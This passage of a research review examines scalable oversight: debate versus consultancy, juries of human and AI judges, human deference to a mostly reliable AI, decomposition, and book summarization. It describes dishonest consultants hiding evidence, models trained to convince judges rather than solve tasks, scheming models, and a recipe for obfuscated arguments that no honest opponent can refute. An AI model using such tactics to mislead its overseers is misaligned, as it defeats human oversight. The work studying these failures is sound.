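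Carro and colleagues point out that their questions had a simple structure and needed no long chains of reasoning, and that no subject experts had checked the statements. A more important limit for the jury proposal is that the debaters had to argue for fixed statements and could not steer the debate towards whatever most jurors get wrong. The experiment therefore measures how juries perform on average, not how they would perform against an AI trained to beat them.

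These participants mostly had weak opinions. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested judges with strong ones. From 650 candidates, the researchers selected 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, who judged factual claims about the disease in 448 debates and 448 consultancies. The judges could question the AI, a version of GPT-4o with access to sources. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent, while consultancy left it about the same (61.4 per cent before and 60.0 after).

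Consultants did the most damage when they were wrong and the judge was right, persuading roughly half of those judges to abandon the correct answer. With a consultant, accuracy fell from 63.4 to 55.9 per cent among judges with mainstream views and rose from 59.3 to 64.3 per cent among sceptics. Debate's advantage over consultancy was about 15 points for mainstream judges and under 5 for sceptics, and the sceptics' result could be due to chance. When claims about climate change are included, Rahman and colleagues put debate's advantage at between 4 and 10 per cent.

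After a debate, the two groups of judges were almost equally accurate, at 71.1 per cent for the mainstream group and 69.0 per cent for the sceptics. If the two groups were wrong about different claims, a jury drawn from both would do better than a jury drawn from one group alone. Testing this would mean combining their verdicts on the same claims.

### What a jury costs

Each session in the study by Rahman and colleagues took about 11 minutes, and judges of debates were right about 70 per cent of the time. A jury of three would use 33 minutes of judges' time and, if their errors were independent, would be right 78.4 per cent of the time. The extra 22 minutes would prevent 0.084 wrong verdicts on average, so the jury is worth the time only if a wrong verdict is at least as bad as losing about four and a half hours of a judge's time. If the jurors' errors are as correlated as in the example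 with *ρ* = 0.29, that threshold rises to 15 hours.

The developer can save some of this time by calling the third juror only when the first two disagree. The verdict is always the same as with a full jury, but the third juror is needed in only 42 per cent of cases, and the break-even point falls from about four and a half hours to three. Leaving out discussion saves more time. *Judicial error by groups and individuals* (van Dijk, Sonnemans and Bauw, 2014) studied decisions in criminal cases and found that having more than one judge reduces error effectively, but judges don't need to deliberate about every case.

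Choosing a better judge may save even more time. One person who is right 80 per cent of the time beats three who are each right 70 per cent of the time, and takes a third of the hours. Finding that person requires questions with known answers and some reason to think that skill on them carries over to other questions. A judge's reported confidence is a rough substitute for this test. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, judges who reported a confidence of at least 85 after the debate were right 75 per cent of the time, but they gave only 28 per cent of the verdicts.

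A jury on every debate may also be partly redundant for training, because a model that learns to predict verdicts from many different people already averages out their individual errors, even if each debate has only one judge. A developer with a fixed budget could get three debates judged once each instead of one debate judged three times. The jury is more useful where a single verdict matters by itself, such as one that decides whether a system may be used.

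A jury can also weaken each juror's incentive to check answers. For the earlier judge, a check finds 40 per cent of errors, takes effort valued at 0.5 and brings a gain of 1.0. On a jury of three that rejects answers by majority, this judge's objection decides the verdict only when exactly one of the other jurors has also found the error. If both of the others check, this happens 48 per cent of the time, so the gain from checking falls to 0.48, just under the value of the effort, and the judge does better to defer. If neither of them checks, one objection changes nothing and the judge has no reason to check. Paying jurors for their own verdicts instead of the jury's would restore the incentive, but the designer would again have to measure effort to know how much to pay.

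The jurors' errors would also be correlated, because people who face the same time limit and trust the AI equally have reason to skip the same checks. Three jurors who all defer to an AI provide no more oversight than one who does. Recruiting jurors with different knowledge helps only if the difference affects what they check.

### AI models in place of people

A jury of AI judges takes almost no human time. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues used AI judges as stand-ins for people on nine tasks with 128 questions each, calling the models about five million times. By comparison, people spent around 164 hours on the 896 sessions in the study by Rahman and colleagues.

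The judges, which ranged from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro, did better with debate than with consultancy on every task. But debate clearly beat letting the judge answer alone only when the debaters could read an article that the judge could not. On mathematics, logic and general knowledge, it helped a little or not at all. When consultants chose which answer to defend, judges believed them as readily when they chose the wrong one as when they chose the right one. Judges followed a debater's wrong choice less often, because an opponent argued against it. Kenton and colleagues suspected that their judges were at a disadvantage because developers mostly train models to answer questions rather than to weigh two sides. They suggested running the comparison with people.

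Carro and colleagues also gave the debates from their human experiments to AI judges. They chose models weaker than the debaters to imitate a person overseeing a stronger AI.

| AI judge | Right before debate (%) | Right after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 96.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 | 91.3 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 84.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 78.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8 | 90.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3 | 47.5 |

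Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma were statistically significant. Carro and colleagues think the models had already learned most of these facts in training, so they had little to learn from the debate. To imitate people who are mistaken, the researchers also instructed the models to hold a true or a false belief about the topic. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 50.3 to 60.1 per cent, but Claude Sonnet 4 became more accurate when its assigned belief was true and less accurate when it was false. The instructions were to keep the belief but also to give it up if the arguments were strong enough, so the results partly reflect how each model resolved that conflict.

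Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found in *When does debate help a weak judge?* that debate beats consultancy only if the AI judge is above a threshold of ability. Irving and Askell had expected such a threshold for human judges. Testing debate with a weak model as the judge can therefore make it look useless even when a more capable judge would benefit from it.

Juries of AI models did not solve the problem. Panels of seven were no more accurate than panels of three. When Carro and colleagues had three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discuss a debate until they agreed, the panels' accuracy fell from 49.0 to 44.0 per cent. More than half of the judges in a minority changed their answer, compared with 5 per cent of those in a majority. When agreement was not required, lone judges with the right answer abandoned it more often than lone judges with the wrong answer corrected it. Discussion did improve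 the accuracy of seven-judge panels built from different models and personas, from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent, but the study varied both at once, so the source of the improvement is unclear.

Even models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two AI responses. Each was right more than 90 per cent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they provided only as much information as 1.4 independent judges. Adding weaker models raised this number. On one set of questions, it rose from 1.9 for six leading models to 3.8 when five smaller models were added. The larger panel was still less accurate on those questions than the three best models, at 91.5 per cent against 93.3, because the smaller models' errors were more independent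 but also much more frequent.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, got a similar result with nine models from seven companies, which judged whether one sentence follows from another. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.02 per cent expected of independent judges of the same ability. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

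Kohli estimates that people's errors are more independent, and that ten people are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges. But the study treated the majority answer of 100 people as correct, so a mistake that most of them made counted as the right answer. The estimate therefore leaves out the shared human errors that would harm a jury most.

### Would a protocol tuned on AI judges suit people?

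Michael and colleagues penalised their human judges for every extra round because real judges have limited time and attention. An AI judge can read another round in seconds. Under the rule for when to check an answer, almost any check is worthwhile for an AI judge because checking takes it almost no effort. A developer who chose the length of a debate by testing it on AI judges would have little reason to keep it short enough that people wouldn't skim. AI judges also have weaknesses that may call for different settings. All nine of Kohli's models tended to prefer whichever response was labelled A, even though their instructions warned against this.

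The results from Carro and colleagues show how far such tuning could go wrong. Debate helped people, but a developer who tested it only on Claude Sonnet 4 would probably have dropped it. A consultant also made people much more confident, while Claude's average confidence fell from 85 to 81. Developers would need to measure people separately for any setting that depends on confidence, such as when to end a debate.

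Personas are one attempt to make AI judges more human. Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o the age, education, politics and COVID-19 beliefs of each of their participants. After debates, these judges were right 78.5 per cent of the time when the debaters knew the persona and 77.3 per cent when they did not. The people themselves were right 70.1 per cent of the time, and GPT-4o without a persona 69.8 per cent. The personas made the model more accurate, but it still didn't closely match the person's judgments. After a debate, the AI judge and the matching human gave the same verdict 66 per cent of the time, compared with the 61 per cent expected from their accuracies if their errors were unrelated. Without a persona, agreement was slightly higher, at 68 per cent.

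An AI trained on an AI judge's verdicts may learn to convince the judge instead of solving the task. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a report from Google DeepMind, warns that convincing the judge is often easier.

Low agreement with people makes an AI model a poor substitute for a human judge, but it could make the model a useful addition to a human panel. The figures from Rahman and colleagues imply a correlation of only about 0.1 to 0.2 between human and AI errors, compared with the 0.56 that Hossain and colleagues found among three leading models, though the tasks were different. Carro and colleagues put people and AI models on the same panel, but the models argued for assigned statements instead of giving their own verdicts, so the experiment did not test whether adding their votes would help.

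## Where human judges with limited time go wrong

Human judges often give wrong verdicts. Modelling a judge's effort, bounding the judge's errors and changing the judge are all responses to this problem, but they assume different causes. Quicker, easier checks and higher pay should make judges more accurate if they fail because checking takes too much time and effort, but will achieve little if they lack knowledge, never see the crucial evidence or misread it.

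The evidence comes from experiments with questions whose answers the researchers knew. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues showed people one argument for each of two answers. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), they added a round of replies. Bowman and colleagues let people question an AI assistant, and Michael and colleagues compared consultancy with debate. More recently, Recchia and colleagues ran two experiments with an AI that was right three times out of four. The table compares judges' accuracy with and without one aid in each experiment.

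| Experiment | Time per question | Aid | Correct without it (%) | Correct with it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-turn debate, 2022 | 90 seconds | Arguments for both answers | 72–74 | 68–72 |
| Two-turn debate, 2022 | 5 minutes per verdict | Arguments and replies | 81 | 78 |
| Exam questions, 2022 | No limit | Chat with an AI | 57 | 75 |
| Timed reading, 2022 | 5 minutes | Chat with an AI | 49 | 77 |
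| Consultancy and debate, 2023 | No limit, but extra rounds cost points | A second debater | 74 | 84 |
| Chat with an AI, 2025 | 7 minutes (median) | Arguments for both answers | 69 | 73 |
| Online research, 2025 | About 20 minutes | AI-written research questions | 74 | 73 |

Guessing would give 25 per cent on the exam questions and the timed reading, which offered four options, and 50 per cent everywhere else.

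### Short debates about stories

In the one-turn experiment, Parrish and colleagues hired professional writers to read stories of about 5,000 words and argue for a right or a wrong answer in at most 500 characters. Each argument came with one to three short quotations. The judges were 194 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers who could look at the story for 90 seconds, far too little time to read it. Each judge saw only the story for some questions, the story and the quotations for others, and the story, quotations and arguments for the rest.

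Judges who had only the story were right 63 to 70 per cent of the time, depending on how the researchers had picked the wrong answer. Quotations raised this to between 72 and 74 per cent, but arguments did not improve accuracy. Judges who said in a survey afterwards that they had read the quotations were more accurate than those who had not, while reading the arguments made no difference.

The judges rarely ran out of time. With arguments on the screen, half of them answered within 57 seconds, and judges who took longer on average were no more accurate. In a pilot with limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds, the length of the limit made almost no difference.

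Workers' time still had value. They earned 15 cents a question plus 40 cents for a right answer, so someone who was right 70 per cent of the time made about 43 cents a question in at most 90 seconds. If another question was waiting, spending the unused 33 seconds on this one meant giving up about 16 cents. To be worth it, those seconds had to raise the chance of a right answer by about 40 percentage points. Stopping early was sensible, and a longer limit gave workers no reason to stop later.

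The judges also responded to cues they could notice without effort. Every ten extra words in an argument made them about one percentage point more likely to choose the answer it supported, although arguments for wrong answers were just as long as arguments for right ones. Each extra quotation added about four points.

For the two-turn experiment, Parrish and colleagues tried out 32 freelancers and kept the 16 who judged best. These judges had up to five minutes for a first verdict and five more for a second. Some read replies to the opening arguments before giving their second verdict. Judges could abstain, and the table includes only the questions they answered. Neither the arguments nor the replies made a reliable difference.

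Partway through, the researchers changed the bonuses so that judges would abstain unless they were at least 75 per cent sure, up from 60. Abstentions rose from 7 or 8 per cent of verdicts to between 20 and 26 per cent, but accuracy on the remaining questions did not reliably improve. The payment for abstaining rose from 15 to 20 cents, which gave unsure judges more reason to abstain. But the difference in pay between a fully confident right answer and a fully confident wrong one fell from $1.20 to $1.00, so judges had no extra reason to read more carefully, even though Parrish and colleagues describe the new bonuses as a higher-stakes setting.

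### Questioning an AI assistant

Bowman and colleagues hired ten people and gave them an early Anthropic chat model that was often wrong. Five answered specialised exam questions, and the other five answered questions about stories under the five-minute limit. They earned at least $20 an hour but nothing extra for right answers, and saw the correct answer after each question.

People working with the AI did much better than people or the AI alone. On the exam questions, the AI scored 57 per cent when asked directly and 66 per cent with the best prompting method, while people who could question it scored 75 per cent. On the stories, the figures were 59, 67 and 77 per cent.

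These averages exclude one person per task who had done far better than the others without help. The person excluded from the story task scored 89 per cent with five minutes per question and no AI, which was higher than the other four's average with AI. A time limit that severely handicaps one judge can therefore have little effect on another.

The AI also made people more confident. On the exam questions, average confidence rose from 54 to 80 per cent, so participants went from slightly underestimating to slightly overestimating themselves. Bowman and colleagues sometimes saw participants accept false claims that sounded plausible, because they knew too little about the subject and had few ways to check.

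When the questions were about a story, participants checked what the AI told them by asking for a quotation that contained the answer, then searching the text for it. On the exam questions they had no text to check against, but they learned to trust the AI's facts more than its arithmetic and to ask about each option separately.

Recchia and colleagues found in the transcripts that questioning the AI more was not associated with better answers on the exam. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages in conversations that ended in a right answer and 5.6 in those that ended in a wrong one. People did best when they asked the AI nothing. The pattern also appeared in a repeat of the experiment with a stronger model, but not in the story task. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants answered the exam questions they knew and took the AI's answer for the rest.

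A rough calculation shows that this strategy could account for the whole gain. Suppose participants knew 43 per cent of the answers and guessed among four options on the rest. Alone, they would score 57 per cent, which matches their actual score. If they instead accepted the AI's answer to every question they didn't know, and it was right on 57 per cent of those, they would score about 76 per cent, close to the 75 per cent they scored with the AI. The assumption about the AI's accuracy is generous, since some questions are probably hard for both people and AI.

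We can't tell from the transcripts whether people answered the questions they knew and deferred to the AI on the rest. Someone who questions the AI critically will also send more messages about harder questions and get more of those wrong. But if Recchia and colleagues are right, the experiment combined people's knowledge with the AI's and involved little oversight. Once an AI knows everything its judge knows, answering what you know and deferring on the rest gives the same answers as deferring on everything.

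### When the judge cannot see the evidence

In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, judges saw only quotations from the story. They were right 84 per cent of the time after debates and 74 per cent after consultancies. More skilled human debaters made judges more accurate in debate and less accurate in consultancy. In a review of this work, Zhang and colleagues point out that many errors in consultancies arose because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence.

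In Khan and colleagues' *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, human judges reached 88 per cent accuracy with AI debaters, compared with 60 per cent for people who had neither a debate nor the story. The judges' confidence also matched their accuracy better with debate than with consultancy. At every minimum confidence level the researchers set, the remaining debate verdicts were more accurate than the remaining consultancy verdicts.

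Both experiments show that an opponent can bring out evidence that a lone consultant hides. But the consultant was wrong half the time, so we can learn little from these experiments about how closely people check an AI they have good reason to trust.

### An AI that is right three times in four

Recchia and colleagues designed their first experiment so that participants would know few of the answers. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Each of the 192 participants, recruited online, answered four two-option questions, first alone and then after chatting with OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The researchers had collected the model's own answers beforehand, and these were right on exactly three of each person's four questions. Half of the participants also read AI-written arguments for both answers before the chat.

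Participants working alone were right 55 per cent of the time. After the chat they were right 71 per cent of the time, significantly less than the 75 per cent they would have scored by always taking the AI's original answer. Those who had not seen the arguments scored 69 per cent, clearly below 75 per cent. Those who had seen them scored 73 per cent, and their shortfall could have been due to chance.

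Too much deference can't explain a score below the AI's own. Each participant had one question that the AI had answered wrongly, and 72 of the 192 participants got that question right. Judging from the overall score, participants also missed about 100 of the 576 questions that the AI had answered correctly. Departing from the AI's original answer was therefore right only about four times in ten. With two options, it improves the score only if it is right more than half of the time.

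Not all of the 72 successes came from skilled investigation. In 20 of them, the AI simply gave the right answer when the participant asked again, and it may have switched from right to wrong in other conversations. In 40, the participant caught the AI contradicting itself, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would fail against an AI that lies consistently or holds a consistent but false belief.

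Reading arguments for both answers made people defer less to the AI. After an average shift, someone who began at 50 per cent would have given the AI's answer an 83 per cent chance of being right without the arguments and 74 per cent with them. When the AI was wrong, people who had read the arguments were more accurate. However, the researchers had not planned that comparison, and their planned test of whether arguments helped people tell right AI answers from wrong ones found no effect. The overall gain in accuracy of four percentage points could also be due to chance.

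The second experiment gave judges much more time. Recchia and colleagues recruited 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom, who each answered 48 questions on the same subjects over several weeks. For each question, participants gave a first estimate, read an answer from GPT-4 and revised their estimate. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without AI, before giving a final verdict. They knew the AI was usually but not always right, and its actual accuracy was again 75 per cent. Half the participants also received six AI-written questions to guide their research.

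The guidance did not help. People who had it were right 73 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent for people without it. Experts reviewed the guidance for the twelve questions the AI had answered wrongly and judged only 39 per cent of the suggestions likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

Participants' confidence in the AI's answer rose on average after their research, even when the answer was wrong. It rose less for wrong answers, so they did pick up some signs of error. But many took their failure to find contrary evidence as support for the AI. One participant, struggling with a legal question, wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

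Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which an oversight protocol with human judges had beaten open consultancy with a leading model. Their own two experiments used simple aids and non-expert judges, and neither included a multi-round debate. Recchia and other colleagues studied debate in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026).

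### Failures that a model of effort predicts

The clearest mistake is deferring to a mostly reliable AI. Anyone in the second experiment who accepted all 48 of the AI's answers would have scored exactly 75 per cent. Participants averaged almost the same, and the scores of those without guidance had a standard deviation of only four percentage points. Ten other people who did the same research without seeing the AI's answers averaged 73 per cent, with a standard deviation of 12 points. The best two of these ten scored 90 and 88 per cent, higher than any of the 106 people who had the AI's answers, and the worst two scored 50 and 58 per cent. The AI's answers seem to have brought nearly everyone's score close to the AI's own, which helped weak researchers and held back strong ones.

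The small spread also suggests that participants made the same mistakes. If each had an independent 74 per cent chance of getting each question right, chance alone would have produced a standard deviation of about six points. The actual figure of four points means that most people got the same easy questions right and the same hard ones wrong, so combining their answers would have corrected few of the AI's errors.

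Pay may explain why people didn't try harder. The last 39 participants earned $17.50 for each question they completed, plus $15 for each right answer. They could research for longer than 20 minutes, but few did. Deferring to the AI already earned them three quarters of the bonus on average. If another 20 minutes would have exposed half of the AI's errors, it would have added an average of 0.25 × 0.5 × $15, or about $1.90, compared with $17.50 for completing another question.

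A model of effort also predicts much of what happened in the one-turn debates. Workers stopped when more reading would have cost them money, and they relied on an argument's length, which they could see at a glance. They benefited from quotations, which made the story quicker to search, as did Bowman's participants when they asked the AI for quotations. The maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues are still the strongest evidence that effort matters, because they directly varied the pay and the difficulty of checking.

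The model doesn't fully explain even deference, though. In the first experiment by Recchia and colleagues, a right answer earned no extra money, so someone who cared only about pay and effort would have accepted the AI's answer at once. Participants had to spend at least two minutes per question on average, but the typical person spent seven. They must have wanted to be right for other reasons, such as interest or pride, and a designer would have to measure how strongly those reasons motivate judges.

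### Failures with other causes

Even a judge who reads the transcript carefully can fail if a consultant leaves out the one passage that would settle the question. Reducing the penalty for extra rounds would help only if the judge suspected that something was missing, whereas an opposing debater already knows what to look for.

Lack of knowledge is also different from lack of effort. A person who has never studied the law of evidence may read the right page and not recognise that it decides the case. In the earlier rule for checking, *d* (the chance that a check finds an error) is then low however long the person works. The rule correctly predicts that such a person will give up, but it doesn't show a designer how to help them succeed.

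In their first experiment, Recchia and colleagues told half of the participants that they could earn a £6 bonus on top of their £18.16. The offer made no difference to accuracy or deference, but this is weaker evidence against a model of effort than it seems, because the bonus did not reward right answers. After the experiment, the researchers had GPT-3.5 imitate each participant's way of questioning on 72 new questions. The participant would win the £6 only if this raised the model's accuracy by at least ten percentage points from 75 per cent. Nobody won, although one person's method reached 84.9 per cent.

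A participant who expected a one in twenty chance of winning the bonus would have valued it at 30 pence, for about half an hour's work. They could also have won it while getting all their own questions wrong. A model of effort predicts that such a bonus would barely change accuracy, so finding no change is only weak evidence against the model.

Scarce effort is a weaker explanation for rising confidence in wrong answers, because these participants did the research. Part of the rise may be reasonable. Suppose a judge thinks the AI's answer has a 75 per cent chance of being right, and that a search would expose a wrong answer 40 per cent of the time and never cast doubt on a right one. If the search turns up nothing, the judge should become 83 per cent confident, even if the answer is wrong and the search missed the error.

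The judge's average confidence in wrong answers should still fall. If the search exposes 40 per cent of errors, as the judge believes, confidence drops to zero for those answers and rises from 75 to 83 per cent for the rest, for an average of 50 per cent. Recchia and colleagues found that average confidence rose, which could happen if judges overestimate how many errors their searches expose. If they believe a search exposes 40 per cent of errors when it exposes 5 per cent, their average confidence in wrong answers rises from 75 to 79 per cent.

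Saving effort doesn't produce this mistake, since someone who overestimates how well searching works should search more. Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes and to give it too much weight. That would have much the same effect, because people looking for supporting evidence seldom find contradictions. The material online could also have been misleading in the same way as the AI, which may have learned its wrong answers from similar pages.

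A defender of the model could reply that participants may not have thought hard for the full 20 minutes they spent at the computer. They might have saved effort by searching for the AI's own claims, which is easier than building a case against them. This is plausible, but so far it is only an after-the-fact explanation. Researchers could test it by using the participants' screen recordings to count how often each person looked for evidence against those claims.

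Higher pay did not remove the problem, since confidence in wrong answers also rose among the 39 people who earned $15 for each right answer. But they joined later than the others and received different instructions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pay. The bonus also gave them little reason to look beyond the AI's answer, as the calculation above shows.

### What a decisive experiment would vary

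None of these experiments varied time, stakes and the effort needed to check claims separately. A pilot for the one-turn debates varied the time limit, but workers who finished early could earn money elsewhere, so a longer limit didn't reduce the earnings they gave up by taking more time. Bowman and colleagues limited time on one task and not on the other, but the tasks also differed in whether people could check the AI's claims. Recchia and colleagues changed the pay, the instructions and the time allowed at once.

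A better experiment would give every judge the same questions and the same AI answers, a quarter of them wrong, and change three things at random:

- **Time.** Judges have either 5 or 20 minutes per question.
- **Stakes.** Catching an error earns either $5 or $30 more than accepting it, with a penalty for rejecting a right answer.
- **Cost of checking.** Everyone can open the document that settles the question. For half of the judges it takes ten minutes to find the decisive passage, and for the others a link leads to it in one.

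Suppose judges value their time and effort at 30 cents a minute, and a check exposes 60 per cent of errors. The expected gain from a check is then 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15 times the stakes, or $0.75 at the low stakes and $4.50 at the high stakes. The ten-minute check costs $3 and the one-minute check costs $0.30, so a model of effort predicts the following.

| Stakes | Time to find the passage | 5-minute limit | 20-minute limit |
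|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 10 minutes | Defer | Defer |
| $5 | 1 minute | Check | Check |
| $30 | 10 minutes | Defer, for lack of time | Check |
| $30 | 1 minute | Check | Check |

The model predicts that people check more when they have more time, more to gain or less to do, and it also predicts when each change should have no effect. Extra time should matter only when the stakes are high and the passage is hard to find. Higher pay should not affect how often judges check if they already have the link. Because judges differ in how they value their time, the researchers would see shifts in how often people check rather than everyone switching at once. They could measure each judge's price for effort beforehand, as Vasconcelos and colleagues did, to set the predictions before seeing any verdicts.

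The researchers should also record whether each judge opens the decisive passage, and ask judges for a probability before they see the AI's answer, after they see it, and after they check it. If judges fail because effort is scarce, those who open the passage should mostly reach the right verdict, and the errors should come from those who don't. If confirmation bias is the main cause, judges will open the passage and still stay with the AI's answer. To distinguish this bias from a lack of knowledge, another group could read the passage without seeing the AI's answer. If this group also gets the question wrong, the passage was too hard for them, but if it gets the question right, the AI's answer misled the others.

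Such a study is feasible. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an improvement from 40 to 50 per cent in how often judges catch the AI's errors, researchers need about 770 verdicts on wrong answers, or 3,100 verdicts in all. They would need somewhat more because each judge gives several verdicts. Recchia and colleagues collected about 5,100 in their second experiment. Testing whether higher pay helps more when checking takes more time or effort requires about four times as many verdicts if the effect on accuracy is the same size. It requires far fewer if researchers measure whether judges opened the passage, because the predicted differences are larger and researchers can use every question, including those the AI answered correctly.

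## Whether decomposition and critiques reduce the judge's work

A protocol can make every step easy for the judge and still take more of the judge's time than reading the whole work would. Suppose a person judges *n* pieces, each piece takes *c* minutes, and combining the results takes *k* minutes. The total effort is

*n* × *c* + *k*

Decomposition saves effort only if this total is less than the time the person would need to judge the whole work directly. If the person couldn't judge the whole work in any amount of time, decomposition may be worth a great deal of effort, but only if the verdicts on the pieces are right.

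Splitting a judging task into pieces does not by itself reduce the total work, because the judge has to learn the context of each piece before judging it. Suppose a report takes 600 minutes to judge as a whole, and we split it into 60 pieces. If each piece takes 10 minutes to judge plus 5 minutes to learn the context, all 60 take 900 minutes, before anyone combines the answers. To save time, the judge has to skip many of the pieces, or each piece has to be much easier to judge than an equal share of the whole.

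### Early experiments with small pieces

*Solving math problems by relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020) describes an experiment in which the main burden was catching up on earlier work. In 2018, 103 programmers worked on mathematical puzzles in ten-minute turns, each passing their notes and code to someone who had not seen the earlier work. They spent 48 hours on 40 puzzles and solved four. One person working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle. The comparison is rough because the participants were inexperienced and many puzzles got only a few turns.

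One participant recalled sometimes needing all ten minutes of a turn to read the puzzle and the notes. On another puzzle, a one-line bug remained at the end of a chain of 41 people. If reading takes eight minutes of every turn, two are left for progress. A puzzle that takes one person an hour, including eight minutes of reading, would then take 26 turns, or more than four hours. The same participant made the most progress when an earlier player had left a self-contained next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

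Ought (2020), a research organisation, tested whether people could judge an argument when each person saw only one step. In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, an expert read a film review and made a clearly true or clearly false claim about it. The expert supported the claim with subclaims and short quotations, and a second expert added quotations meant to undermine each step. Each judge then estimated how likely one step was to hold. A claim counted as true only if every step passed.

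The verdicts were right 55 per cent of the time with the claim alone, 65 per cent with quotations added, and 69 per cent with subclaims as well. Ought chose the pass marks after seeing the results, and two other choices of pass marks lowered the 69 per cent to 59 and 55. The subclaims raised the number of judgements per claim from about 7 to 32, and their gain in accuracy could be due to chance. A review takes only a few minutes to read, so making 32 judgements with written explanations almost certainly took longer than reading the review. Ought wanted to know whether this way of judging works at all, and hoped to use it later on much longer texts.

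At the best setting, the judges rejected 24 of 25 false claims but accepted only 10 of 24 true ones. At a more lenient setting, the judges accepted nine false claims, and in eight of these they had overlooked that part of the claim had no evidence. One claim was that a film featured high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, the reviewer called the characters "kids" and "brats" to comment on immature adults. Other parts of the review made their age clear, but no short quotation did. Someone who read the whole review could have noticed the characters' age without any extra work.

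### Summarising books

OpenAI saved judges much more work with novels. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained versions of the language model GPT-3 to summarise books. Software cut each book into about 200 passages. The model summarised each passage, then summarised groups of 10 to 13 summaries, and continued until a single summary covered the book. People trained the model on one passage or group at a time, by writing sample summaries and by choosing the better of two summaries.

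A person needed more than 12 hours to read a book and another hour to summarise it, while one piece of the decomposed task took 10 to 15 minutes. But each book had about 220 pieces, so doing them all by hand would have taken 37 to 55 hours. People saved time by doing only some of the pieces and relying on the model to apply what it had learned to the rest. A model trained only on the opening passages of books, and on the summaries that joined them, did about as well on whole books as one trained on every level.

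Just over 5 per cent of the best model's summaries scored six out of seven, but on average its summaries were much worse than those written by people. Whole-book summaries also scored lower than summaries of individual pieces, because mistakes at each level carried over to the next. If each of four levels keeps 90 per cent of the important details, the final summary keeps only 66 per cent, although the judge at each level sees a summary that has lost only 10 per cent of the important details in its source.

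Judges compared each summary only with the text it summarized, so a person judging a later summary could not catch a mistake made in an earlier one. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand. The chapter makes clear that this is an invitation to dance, but the model was given only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. A judge who sees only that passage may well approve the summary. Wu and colleagues suggest letting judges consult the original book, which would catch some of these errors but make each summary take longer to judge.

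### Pieces that stay hard to judge

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* argues that research on AI safety doesn't divide into pieces as easy to judge as a one-page summary. For example, judging whether a new AI system is scheming, meaning that it pursues a hidden goal, might require judging how much an experiment on another model, which researchers built to misbehave, can tell us about the new system. Experts may disagree about that too, yet existing protocols assume that one person can give a clear and correct answer to each piece. Decomposition still helps if the pieces are easier to judge than the original question, but nobody knows how often they are in safety research.

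Combining the answers may be just as hard. Suppose ten studies find no sign of scheming, and each had a 50 per cent chance of missing it. If they fail independently, the chance that all ten would miss it is about one in 1,000. But if they all rely on an assumption that has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, and every study would miss the scheming if the assumption were wrong, the chance rises to about one in ten.

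A person who judges the ten studies separately has no reason to notice the shared assumption. Looking for it means comparing all 45 pairs, and even that may not be enough, since three or more studies can be dependent even when every pair is independent. An AI could shorten the work by picking a few key studies, but the judge would then have to trust its selection.

### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

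In a debate, the judge can skip most pieces of an argument because the opponent points to a false one. Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano tested this in 2020 with human debaters and judges, using physics problems. Their first judges were often inattentive, so they selected people who read critically but knew little physics. They also changed the rules to stop several of the debaters' tricks, such as using a vague word and deciding later what it meant. They found no remedy for obfuscated arguments, in which the opponent can't locate the fatal error.

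They illustrated the problem with a huge number that is the product of two primes. In a longer version of their example, Alice wants to persuade the judge that the number is prime. A number that isn't prime has a factor between two and its square root, so she divides the numbers in that span into 1,000 ranges and makes a separate claim for each range that it contains no factor. All but one of these claims are true. Bob knows from a quick test that the number isn't prime, so he knows that one claim is false. To say which one, he would have to narrow down where the factor is, and no known method can do that in a reasonable time for a large enough number. Whichever claim the judge picks will almost certainly be true.

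A careful judge might notice that Alice's argument depends on an impossibly long search while Bob's test is short. Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater could make arguments without this giveaway for all the physics questions they had studied. They also gave a recipe that works for any false claim. Suppose Alice wants to argue that a drug works when it doesn't. She picks a statement that neither debater can settle, such as "the drug reaches the brain", and makes two claims:

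1. The drug reaches the brain.
2. If the drug reaches the brain, it works.

If the drug reaches the brain, the second claim is false, and if it doesn't, the first claim is false. Bob can't tell which claim is false. Alice then splits each claim in the same way, which gives four claims, exactly one of them false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and still only one is false.

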